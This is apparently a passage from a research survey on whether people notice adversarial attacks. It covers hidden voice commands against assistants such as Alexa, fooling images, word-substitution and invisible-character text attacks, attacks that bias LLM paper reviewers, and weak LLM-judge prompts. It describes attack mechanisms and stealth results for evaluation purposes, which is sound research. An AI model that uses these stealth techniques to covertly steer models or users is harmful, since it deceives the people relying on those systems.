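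Yakura and Sakuma conclude that such attacks work "without being noticed by humans". Their main evidence is that no participant heard the hidden phrase. This shows that the phrase was unintelligible, but listeners are very likely to hear a sound almost as strong as a solo cello.

*PhantomSound* (2023) separates these outcomes better. Twenty volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while perturbations played at four distances. They then reported whether they had heard an ordinary noise, heard something abnormal or understood the words. Most people could hear the sound at short range, but fewer than half called it abnormal, and only 10% did at two metres. Talking while listening makes the test more realistic than sitting in silence with headphones. However, 18 of the 20 took part at home, where rooms and equipment vary, and the 10% is only about two people.

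The music that carries an attack also affects what people notice. In *Hearing Without Noticing*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that soft piano exposes even small perturbations, while dense electronic music covers larger ones, and that irregular peaks draw more attention than smooth noise. Their attack uses music selected on this basis. It succeeded every time against voice assistants including Alexa and Gemini, and 55.6% of participants rated the resulting audio as normal music. 10.4% detected speech in it, compared with more than 43% for an earlier attack.

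Xu and colleagues describe the 55.6% who rated the music "normal" as unable to distinguish the attack from harmless music, but a listener may hear a difference and still find the music normal. To interpret the figure, we also need to know what share of people call the original, unaltered music normal, as with the camouflaged images that Duan and colleagues tested.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that imperceptibility is the wrong goal for an attacker, because a defender can inspect the audio at several stages of processing. It defines an attack as surreptitious only if the audio looks typical at all of those stages, and it classes the existing "imperceptible" attacks as overt. A listening test therefore covers only defences that rely on human hearing, and software may detect attacks that listeners miss.

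### Do audio metrics predict what listeners hear?

The best evidence comes from Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They made 18,000 altered ten-second music clips and tested them on 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music. The volunteers used their own headphones in quiet places.

In one task, volunteers rated how similar each altered clip was to its original, from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). At least five people rated each pair. In the other, they heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version that sounded closer to it. Each of 3,000 originals had six altered versions, which make 15 possible pairs, for a total of 45,000 choices. A clip's score was the number of times people chose it. The researchers then compared these scores with a range of metrics:

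| Metric | What it compares | Rank correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | Power of the original and of the change | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | Strength at each frequency | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q | Output of a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| CDPAM, NOMAD and SESQA | Features learned mainly for judging speech | 0.21–0.27 |
| Fréchet audio distance | Statistics of a neural network's features | 0.33–0.44 |
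| The researchers' own metric | Features trained on altered music | 0.65 |

Fréchet audio distance is the audio version of the Fréchet distance for images. It did best with features from MERT, a network trained on music, which suggests that a metric should suit the type of audio. Correlations with the similarity ratings were lower, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for Fréchet audio distance with MERT.

These results are a reason not to rely on any of the standard metrics, but they don't show how well the metrics work on real attacks. The researchers altered the clips with random noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the volume range, and did not optimise any of these to fool a model. Many of the changes were also far from subtle, such as pitch shifts of up to five semitones.

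The mixture of changes particularly disadvantages SNR. A small change in speed soon misaligns the two recordings' waveforms. Subtracting one from the other then leaves about twice the original's power, which gives an SNR of about −3 decibels whether or not people notice the change. SNR might do considerably better on clips that differ only in added noise, which is what most audio attacks produce. Random error in the listeners' scores also lowers every correlation. Each clip appeared in only five comparisons, and the total of 45,000 implies that one person judged each comparison.

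The researchers trained their own metric on the same six kinds of change they used to test it, which gave it an advantage. During training, it also received the type and strength of each change, which nobody would know for a new attack. Its correlation of 0.65 may therefore be lower for other kinds of attack.

Schönherr and colleagues also found a small mismatch between SNR and listeners' ratings. They let the perturbation exceed the masking thresholds by 0, 20 or 40 decibels. Average SNR was best at 20 (21.8 decibels, against 19.4 at 0 and 17.9 at 40), but listeners gave slightly higher ratings at 0. The difference in ratings between 0 and 20 was not significant, so this is only weak evidence. They also state that SNR does not measure perceptible noise.

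Papers on speech attacks often report PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality). Engineers designed it to predict opinion scores for speech sent over telephone networks, and the ITU adopted it in 2001 as recommendation P.862. The program lines up the original and received recordings in time, passes both through a model of hearing and converts the differences into a score. Identical recordings score about 4.5. Because PESQ was designed for telephone problems such as coding distortion and lost fragments of speech, it may misjudge noise that an algorithm has shaped to fool a model. Another common metric, STOI (short-time objective intelligibility), predicts how well people can understand the words. Like a transcription test, it can give a high score to speech with audible noise.

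Chen and colleagues used these metrics as their only evidence of whether people would notice their attack on audio assistants. The reference was a copy of the recording with added echo. For speech, the attack's average PESQ score was 3.16, compared with 2.23 for the better of two conventional methods. The STOI scores were almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.90.

The PESQ scores support the claim that the new method distorts speech less than the conventional ones, but not the description "highly imperceptible". A score of 3.16 is well below the 4.5 for identical recordings, so if PESQ is accurate for this kind of sound, people could hear a difference even between the attack and the echoing copy. If it isn't accurate, the score is still not evidence of stealth.

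Two listening tests would mostly settle whether people notice the attack. In an ABX test, people would try to tell the attacked recording from a copy with only the echo, which would show whether the perturbation is audible apart from the echo. In the second test, other people would hear single recordings, some untouched, some with only the echo and some with the attack, and report whether anything sounded wrong. The second test is closer to what happens when a user plays a meeting recording to an assistant and has never heard the original.

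## Partial understanding and influence without awareness

Someone who says a recording sounded normal may still have heard part of a hidden command, without being sure enough to mention it. A change that people never report might also affect their choices. Researchers who only ask people to describe what they noticed will miss both.

### Commands that almost nobody could write down

In 2016, a team of security researchers made voice commands that a speech recogniser would accept but people would hear as noise. The stronger of their two attacks relied on full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. The team discarded the features of speech that Sphinx doesn't use and packed each speech sound into as little time as possible. When they played the resulting version of "okay google, take a picture" through a loudspeaker, Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100.

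The team asked Mechanical Turk workers to type what they heard. The workers could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers judged that 74% of the transcriptions of normal speech had the right meaning, but only one of the 377 transcriptions of hidden commands did. Three-quarters of those 377 contained no correct words.

In a second test, the team played a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it, and the team concluded that most people did not think it was speech. But workers might also have left it out if they recognized it as speech but couldn't make out any words.

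The weaker attack targeted phones whose recogniser the team could not inspect. The phones recognised the garbled version of "call 911" only 40% of the time. The researchers thought this version was unintelligible, but workers understood it 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the normal version. The team suggested that the phrase may be so familiar to Americans that they were ready to hear it.

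### Easier questions about the same kind of command

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that transcription is an insensitive test because people can fail it even when they perceive a good deal. To pass, they must identify the words and be confident enough to type them. A sensitive test uses an easier task, such as choosing between two answers. For example, some patients with damage to the brain's visual areas cannot say how a line is oriented but answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

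Lepori and Firestone used the 2016 team's code to make new commands with the stronger attack. They ran five experiments, each with 100 Mechanical Turk workers, and registered their predictions, analyses and exclusion rules in advance. Guessing would give 50% in every experiment:

| Experiment | Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick the clip that contains English, when the other is the same clip reversed | 70.6% |
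| 2 | Label a single clip as speech or not speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the word that completes a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, but the two words appear only after the clip has finished | 67.8% (69.8% after a single play) |
| 5 | Solve a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Reversing a clip keeps its length, loudness and frequencies the same, so listeners in the first two experiments had to rely on the patterns of speech, but they did not need to understand any words. Completing a phrase takes a little understanding, although one word can be enough. Someone who catches "crying" in "It is no use crying over spilled" will probably choose "milk".

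The sums require more understanding, but someone who hears only "minus" can still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer, because more subtractions give small answers than large ones. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials in which this guess would be wrong. Listeners were still right 67.8% of the time, which is good evidence that they understood more than the operation. However, a few sums contain their own answer, so a listener who heard only "nine" in "nine minus zero" would probably choose 9.

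These scores disprove the claim that the commands were unintelligible, but the commands were very hard to understand. If listeners either understood a sum completely or guessed, 64.6% correct would mean that they understood about 29% of the sums. The phrases in experiments 3 and 4 were the 20 out of 54 that people had classified most accurately in experiment 2, so a typical command may be harder to understand.

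The 70.6% in the first experiment may be somewhat high too. The exclusion rules left only 56 of the 100 workers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with extra reminders about the attention checks, they kept 73 workers, who were right 63.8% of the time.

### How much help does a forced choice give?

A phone's owner doesn't get a reversed copy of each command to compare it with, or two possible answers to choose from. Someone could therefore object that these experiments measure an ability nobody would use in practice.

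Experiment 2 partly addresses this objection, because listeners judged one clip at a time. They called 63.0% of the commands and 38.5% of the reversed clips speech, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The forced-choice results imply a d′ of about 0.8 in experiment 1 and about 0.5 in its repeat, so listeners seem to have been about as sensitive when they couldn't compare clips. Signal detection theory predicts most of the fall in accuracy from 70.6% to 62.2% if the same listeners switch from forced choice to a yes/no task.

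Experiment 4 addressed the hints that the answer options gave in experiment 3, where a listener could read the options "milk" and "medicine", think of a saying that ends in one of them, and replay the clip to check. In experiment 4, listeners saw the options only after they had heard the whole clip, and they were right 69.8% of the time when they did not replay it. But listeners chose when to replay, and may have done so less often for clips they found easy, so this figure doesn't show how well they would do if they could hear every clip only once.

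Listeners still had some help in every experiment. They knew that the clips contained hidden messages and were concentrating on finding them, and in the last three experiments they eventually saw two possible answers. An unsuspecting user has none of this help. But a user may already know what people usually say to a phone, so a few recognisable sounds from a familiar command could be enough to identify it, as they may have been for "call 911".

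A user also needs to avoid false alarms. With a d′ of 0.6, someone who mistakes only 5% of the reversed clips for speech would recognise about 15% of the commands. Everyday noises are probably easier to distinguish from speech than reversed commands are, so a user at home might do better.

The same criticism applies to the listening tests in which nobody recognised the speech hidden by Yakura and Sakuma or by Schönherr and colleagues. Asking listeners to choose between the hidden phrase and a plausible alternative would be a more demanding test of both attacks.

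### Can people guess what a machine sees?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about images. Some attacks produce "fooling images", which look like abstract patterns or television static but which a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 such patterns and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had given each one. The alternative label came from another of the 48 images. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

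In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% beat chance. Zhou and Firestone asked other participants "What is this?" with the same 48 labels, and 90% beat chance. They also used the altered digits from the study by Papernot and colleagues. They asked people which digit the machine had classified each image as, without allowing the original digit as an answer, and 89% beat chance. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that people cannot perceive the changes to those digits.

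Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often people agree with the machine. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once on average, so two matches count as beating chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as beating chance. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine.

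In the 48-label experiments, average agreement with the machine was about 10%, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on as many as half of the images. But 10% is about five times the 2% expected from guessing, so people did see something relevant. For the digits, average agreement was 16%, compared with 11% from guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the answer options matter. One of the images contains a bright orange curve, which the machine classifies as a volcano. If the other options are random objects, "volcano" is an easy guess. They instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a bright orange curve. Across ten images with four options each, people's agreement with the machine's labels fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with these competing ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

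Agreement also depended on the choice of image. The researchers compared pairs of images that the machine put in the same category with equal confidence. Agreement was well above chance for the images that people thought looked most like the category and below chance for those that looked least like it. For static-like images the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance, and no image did significantly better.

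The task is easy with random alternatives and hard with tempting ones, so neither score measures the true level of agreement. The difference between the scores suggests that people mostly recognised a colour or shape and used it to rule out options. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people would recognise the objects without labels, and compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one.

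Whether the options are realistic depends on the threat model. A driver who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign can list the few speeds a car might misread the sign as, so a short list of options is fair. A short list is less realistic for an abstract pattern on a web page, because the viewer can't list what a model might mistake it for.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also finds limited agreement between people and machines. Sixty participants chose between two labels for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models that had played no part in making or selecting the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, and the four classifiers that the images targeted agreed with people at close to chance.

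### Attacks on people's own judgement

In most of these image experiments, people tried to predict a machine's mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether an attack could cause people to make the same mistake. They used photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages, and altered each one so that ten classifiers would mistake it for the other member of its pair. A filter in front of the classifiers imitated the way human vision blurs towards the edges.

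Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of random patterns, and pressed a button to say which of two things it showed. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small influence is easier to detect.

Any added noise might cause errors by making a photograph harder to see, so as a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The noise kept the same amount and texture but no longer lined up with the object, and it almost never fooled the classifiers.

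Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) include the 2018 experiment in their paper *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They report that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the upside-down control. Two classifiers that had not been used to make the attack gave the attacker's intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time.

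The upside-down control has a weakness, because the original perturbation might cover the parts of the object that people need to see. In a later version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked photographs and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such obstruction may explain some of the original effect.

Another condition from 2018 largely avoids the problem. People saw a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards either "cat" or "dog", and had to choose one of those two answers. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour either answer. People still chose the attack's target more often than chance in all three groups, so the attack influenced which answer they chose.

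The experiment does not show that the influence went unnoticed. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately used changes large enough to notice, up to 32 out of 255, or 40 in the aeroplane condition. They also report that people with unlimited time could generally name the objects correctly.

### Small shifts when people can look as long as they like

Veerabadran and colleagues next tested smaller changes, from 2 to 16 out of 255, without a time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Both versions clearly showed the same thing, so the subject of the photograph could not settle the choice. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

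| The two images | Choices in the direction the attack predicts (95% interval) | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to a machine, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | The attack may simply sharpen or blur the cat |
| Something else altered towards "cat", and the same image with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% | The two changes may not be equally visible |
| Something else altered towards "cat", and the same image altered towards another category | 55–57% | The question can seem absurd, such as which omelette looks more like a cat |

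The third design is the most convincing because the researchers asked about both categories using the same pairs. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted image would choose the same image for both questions, but people's choices changed with the question. The three designs also have different weaknesses, so no single weakness easily explains all the results.

The effect on people was very small at the lowest strength, a change of 2 out of 255. In the third design, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time at this strength, while a neural network that had not been used to make the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The published statistics imply a 90% interval of about 51% to 53% for people, which is above 50% but well within the ±5-point margin used earlier as an example for equivalence tests. If people otherwise guessed, the attack would have determined about 4%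 of their choices.

The attack shifted people's choices when they had almost no other basis for choosing. Being fooled would mean looking at one picture of an omelette and calling it a cat. When participants labelled single images directly, they made relatively few errors, even at the highest attack strength.

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could still matter across a large population. If a million people had to choose between two otherwise equal images, a 52% preference for one would give it 20,000 more choices than an even split. But people usually have other reasons for choosing, and these could easily outweigh this small effect. The researchers mention that a politician's photograph might be made to look more trustworthy, but they did not test this or any real decision.

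The model used to make an attack also affects how much it influences people. In a further experiment at the highest attack strength, people chose between images made with vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another, and images made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. They chose the transformer images about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Results from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

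### Larger changes and different models

Veerabadran and colleagues took their first experiment from the 2018 paper, so that experiment is not an independent replication. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides separate evidence that small changes designed with ordinary networks have only a very weak effect on how people categorise images. Changes designed with hardened networks had a much stronger effect. At a 2-norm budget of 30, ten times the budget used to harden the networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

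Those changes were still much smaller than the usual distance between two natural photographs. But if most people now see a different object, it is hard to call them wrong, because the attack may have turned the image into a reasonable picture of something else. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that their changes generally did not alter what people saw when given enough time to look.

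*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks can also mislead people who have enough time to look. The original label is then no longer a fair standard for judging the model, because a model that gives the same answer as most people would count as fooled, which would inflate the attack success rate. Researchers can avoid this by having people label the altered images before scoring the model.

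### Choosing a test for each claim

If a defence depends on users speaking up, the right test is to ask unsuspecting participants to describe what they noticed in their own words. If they don't describe a hidden command, that supports the claim that few users would report its content, but not the claim that the command is unintelligible.

Researchers need a forced-choice task and an equivalence test to claim that people cannot perceive or understand something. The task should include some wrong answers chosen at random and others chosen to be close to the right answer. Researchers should publish the average accuracy for each type, because the share of participants who beat chance can make a slight ability look almost universal.

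To claim that an attack influences people, researchers must measure a shift in their choices compared with a control with the same amount of change. To show that the influence happens without awareness, which matters for legal rules on subliminal techniques, they must also test whether people can detect the change in the same images. In the threshold experiment by Sen and colleagues, people noticed one attack on the panda at a strength of 4, so some of the changes Veerabadran and colleagues used were probably visible.

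## Meaning, naturalness and suspicion in altered text

A change to a pixel or a sound can be too small for people to perceive, but anyone who compares an altered text with its original can find every substituted word. The covertness of attacks that change words therefore depends on whether the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical and doesn't make readers suspicious.

Much of the research concerns classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that advises readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" makes the classifier call the review positive, although any person would still call it negative. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023)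 gives an example in which the substitution reverses the sentiment, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. The original review calls an actress "the only reason to watch this silly film", and the attack replaces "silly" with "wonderful".

### Four criteria

Morris and colleagues propose four criteria for altered text, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

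| Criterion | What it requires | A change that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The criteria that apply depend on the setting. "Gonna" looks wrong in a sonnet but ordinary in a text message. Readers of a pirated document, like viewers of a pirated boxing match, may know that someone altered it and not care.

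The researchers tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier fails. They asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the original and altered texts were, which favours the attacker because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

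To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues showed workers a shuffled mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler. The workers called 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, and the two rates give a d′ of about 1.1.

### What happened when the constraints were tightened

Attack programs check whether altered text keeps its meaning by converting words and sentences into lists of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. TextFooler accepted substitute words with a similarity as low as 0.5. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge substitutions at different levels of similarity, and raised the minimum to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker.

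Making TextFooler stricter cut its attack success rate on five datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 58.8%. That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.5, so the altered reviews were still somewhat noticeable.

Much of the original success therefore came from substitutions that people would not accept. The fall in the success rate probably overstates how much, because a computed limit also rejects good substitutions. For example, TextFooler fooled the classifier by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair paraphrase, but the stricter version found no acceptable change to that review. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar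 checker raised it by less than two points.

Computed limits can also be too lenient. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2023) found that four widely used substitution methods produced many words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and that the usual automatic checks missed many of the resulting bad examples.

### A study with 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study. They used nine word-replacement attacks to fool DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp. No text was longer than 50 words. They recruited 200 of their 378 participants through Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels.

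Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and without the originals. For each, they labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals and rated how well the alterations preserved the meaning.

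The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates:

| Attack | Correct sentiment | Called computer-altered | d′ | Clarity (1–4) | Preserved meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 0.8 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 1.1 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 0.9 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 0.7 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 1.0 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
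| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 1.1 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.3 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 1.2 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 1.1 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 1.1 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues call the first measure validity, meaning that people still give the text its original label. Four attacks scored close to the unaltered texts, but with BAE and CLARE people did little better than chance. Every attack raised suspicion well above the 21.4% false-alarm rate. The d′ for TextFooler almost exactly matches the one from the 2020 study, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one group of participants.

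Participants suspected altered texts far more often when the meaning was unclear to them. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of the changed words. The published counts imply that the attacks changed roughly a quarter of the words on average, so picking words at random would have found about a quarter of the changed ones.

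Texts with more changed words were more suspicious and less clear, and kept less of their original meaning. But the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right sentiment. One likely reason is that a single word can reverse a review's sentiment, as "wonderful" did, while ten harmless substitutions may not change it.

The findings on grammar are probably reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But participants answered whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting errors, people were more suspicious of bad grammar, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why the attacks with the fewest reported errors seemed to add the most errors when participants saw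 the originals (the correlation across the nine attacks is −0.91). It would also explain why participants seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

### Why earlier studies favoured the attacks

The papers that introduced these nine attacks used between zero and six human judges each. The researchers were testing their own attacks, and most did not ask whether the text looked altered. Small panels are also unreliable because people disagree about altered text. In the 2020 study, ten workers rated how well each text kept its meaning, and on average only about five of them chose the same rating.

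The 2023 study may have put the attacks at some disadvantage, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with many changed words, up to 40% of the total. TextFooler changed about 27% of the words in its texts on average, compared with 19% in the 2020 study's attacks on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The higher share probably made little difference for TextFooler, since people spotted its texts equally well in both studies.

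### Are the attacks impractical wherever people read the text?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing text attacks are "impractical in real-world scenarios where humans are involved". If mislabelling and suspicion were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would keep their label and escape suspicion, compared with 70% of the unaltered ones. That is a serious loss for the attacker, but someone who posts thousands of messages could accept it.

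The participants also expected altered texts, which made up half of the texts they saw first. With the same d′ of 1.05, a reader who did not expect them and wrongly suspected 1% of normal texts would catch about 10% of the altered ones, rather than 60%.

An attack can succeed even when it arouses suspicion. For example, an insult with an odd word in it still hurts the person who reads it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept in their discussion that the right criteria depend on the threat model, which is more defensible than their general conclusion.

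The results on validity are harder to dismiss, because an attacker usually needs the text to keep its meaning even if nobody is looking for changes. A fake review meant to damage a restaurant fails if customers read it as praise. But this objection applies mainly to the five attacks that clearly reduced validity.

### Longer documents and changes written by language models

Readers may notice less in long documents. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, altered research papers so that language models would review them more favourably. A human reviewer who uses such a model might still read the paper, so the researchers tested 31 graduate students who knew the field. The students saw a clean paper and an altered one, and either chose the altered one or answered that they couldn't tell. They then looked for the altered paragraph in a single paper, knowing which type of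 attack it contained:

| Attack | Typical change | Couldn't tell which paper | Chose the right paper, if they chose | Found the paragraph, if they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspelling | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Stray punctuation | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Supposed synonym | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Word that fits the context | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | Sentence in biblical style | 24% | 73% | 21% |

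Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest attack because students identified the papers it altered at chance level. The reported percentages are consistent with 29 students, of whom only eight chose a paper and four chose correctly. That 50% is weak evidence because its 95% interval is about 16% to 84%. Stronger evidence is that the other 21 students couldn't tell the papers apart, and that only two of the 26 who later chose a paragraph chose the right one.

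A change that nobody notices can still distort the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". The sentence still reads naturally but describes the opposite kind of task. An automatic similarity score averaged 0.98 for this attack, so it did little to reveal such reversals.

Language models can also choose better substitutes. Wang and colleagues asked one for synonyms that fit each sentence. People gave the resulting reviews the correct label 89.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the originals, and suspected 13.0% of them, compared with 56.5% for TextFooler under the same constraints. However, the study had only two judges, the percentages are consistent with just 46 texts per attack, and the researchers give no suspicion rate for the originals. The attack also succeeded less often, 26% to 54% of the time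 depending on the dataset, compared with 31% to 76% for TextFooler. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which generates altered text with a language model, reports good ratings for meaning and naturalness, but from only four people.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had people and language models rewrite personal statements to mislead a program that judges whether statements are truthful. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the original. The human versions scored lower than the originals, but the models' versions did not. The researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human versions and none of the models' versions. The ratings suggest that models can rewrite a whole statement plausibly, although the raters did not judge whether anyone had altered it.

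The 2023 conclusion still holds fairly well for older word-replacement attacks on short texts, when readers are looking for alterations. It applies poorly to long documents, and probably also to text rewritten by a capable language model. The newer studies are too small, or use questions too different from the 2023 study's, to show how much less people notice in those cases.

### Language models as judges of naturalness

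Some researchers also have language models judge altered text. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their two human judges that the new attack produced the most natural texts. This is limited support, because the judges only ranked three attacks against one another.

The instructions given to a judge can largely determine a text's naturalness score. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that corrupts a language model's stored values while trying to keep its output fluent. The prompt for scoring naturalness tells the judge to be "as generous as possible" and to give 60 to 80 points out of 100 even to meaningless text if some words or phrases are recognisable, so a score of 70 is not evidence that readers would find the text natural.

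Altered text may also manipulate a language model used to judge it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example in which a minimal change raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10. As with images, researchers should compare the model's answers with people's.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical method for that comparison. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. Researchers should run this test on examples from the attack, not on ordinary text.

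### Characters that look identical or do not display

Some attacks change the character codes in a word but leave it looking the same to a reader. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same in many fonts but have different codes, and other characters take up no space on the screen. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that a model's vocabulary may lack these characters, so the model breaks the word into the wrong pieces or treats it as unknown.

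*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that swapping letters for characters that look similar, though not identical, greatly reduced models' performance but affected people only mildly or not at all. Like Papernot and colleagues' results with altered digits, this shows only that people could still read the characters, not whether they noticed the changes.

Whether a change is visible depends on the device and software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three. The paper warns that some of these 130 may still produce symbols or gaps in other browsers or editors.

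A messaging service might remove or replace unusual characters before a message arrives. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent altered messages by SMS and its successor, RCS. The invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Researchers can often check such attacks without participants by displaying the original and altered text on the same device and comparing screenshots. If every pixel matches, no one can tell the versions apart by looking at that screen. If the screenshots differ, people need to judge them, as with altered images. Either way, researchers should report the device, operating system, program, font and text size, because the result may not hold on another screen.

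Researchers should also consider how the reader's software handles altered text. A spelling checker might underline a word that looks correct, and a search for that word might fail to find it. A screen reader might mispronounce it, so a blind user could notice a change that a sighted user cannot see.

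## Covertness in evaluations of deployed systems

An attack on a deployed system does damage when the model does what the attacker wants and nobody notices in time to prevent the harm. Researchers usually measure these two conditions separately. They run the attack on one set of items to get a success rate, show people another set to get a detection rate, and publish both. But the two rates don't determine how often an attack works unnoticed.

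Suppose an attack works in 40 of 100 trials and people miss it in 50 of 100. Two very different attacks fit that description:

| | Worked, unnoticed | Worked, noticed | Failed, unnoticed | Failed, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Attack B | 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

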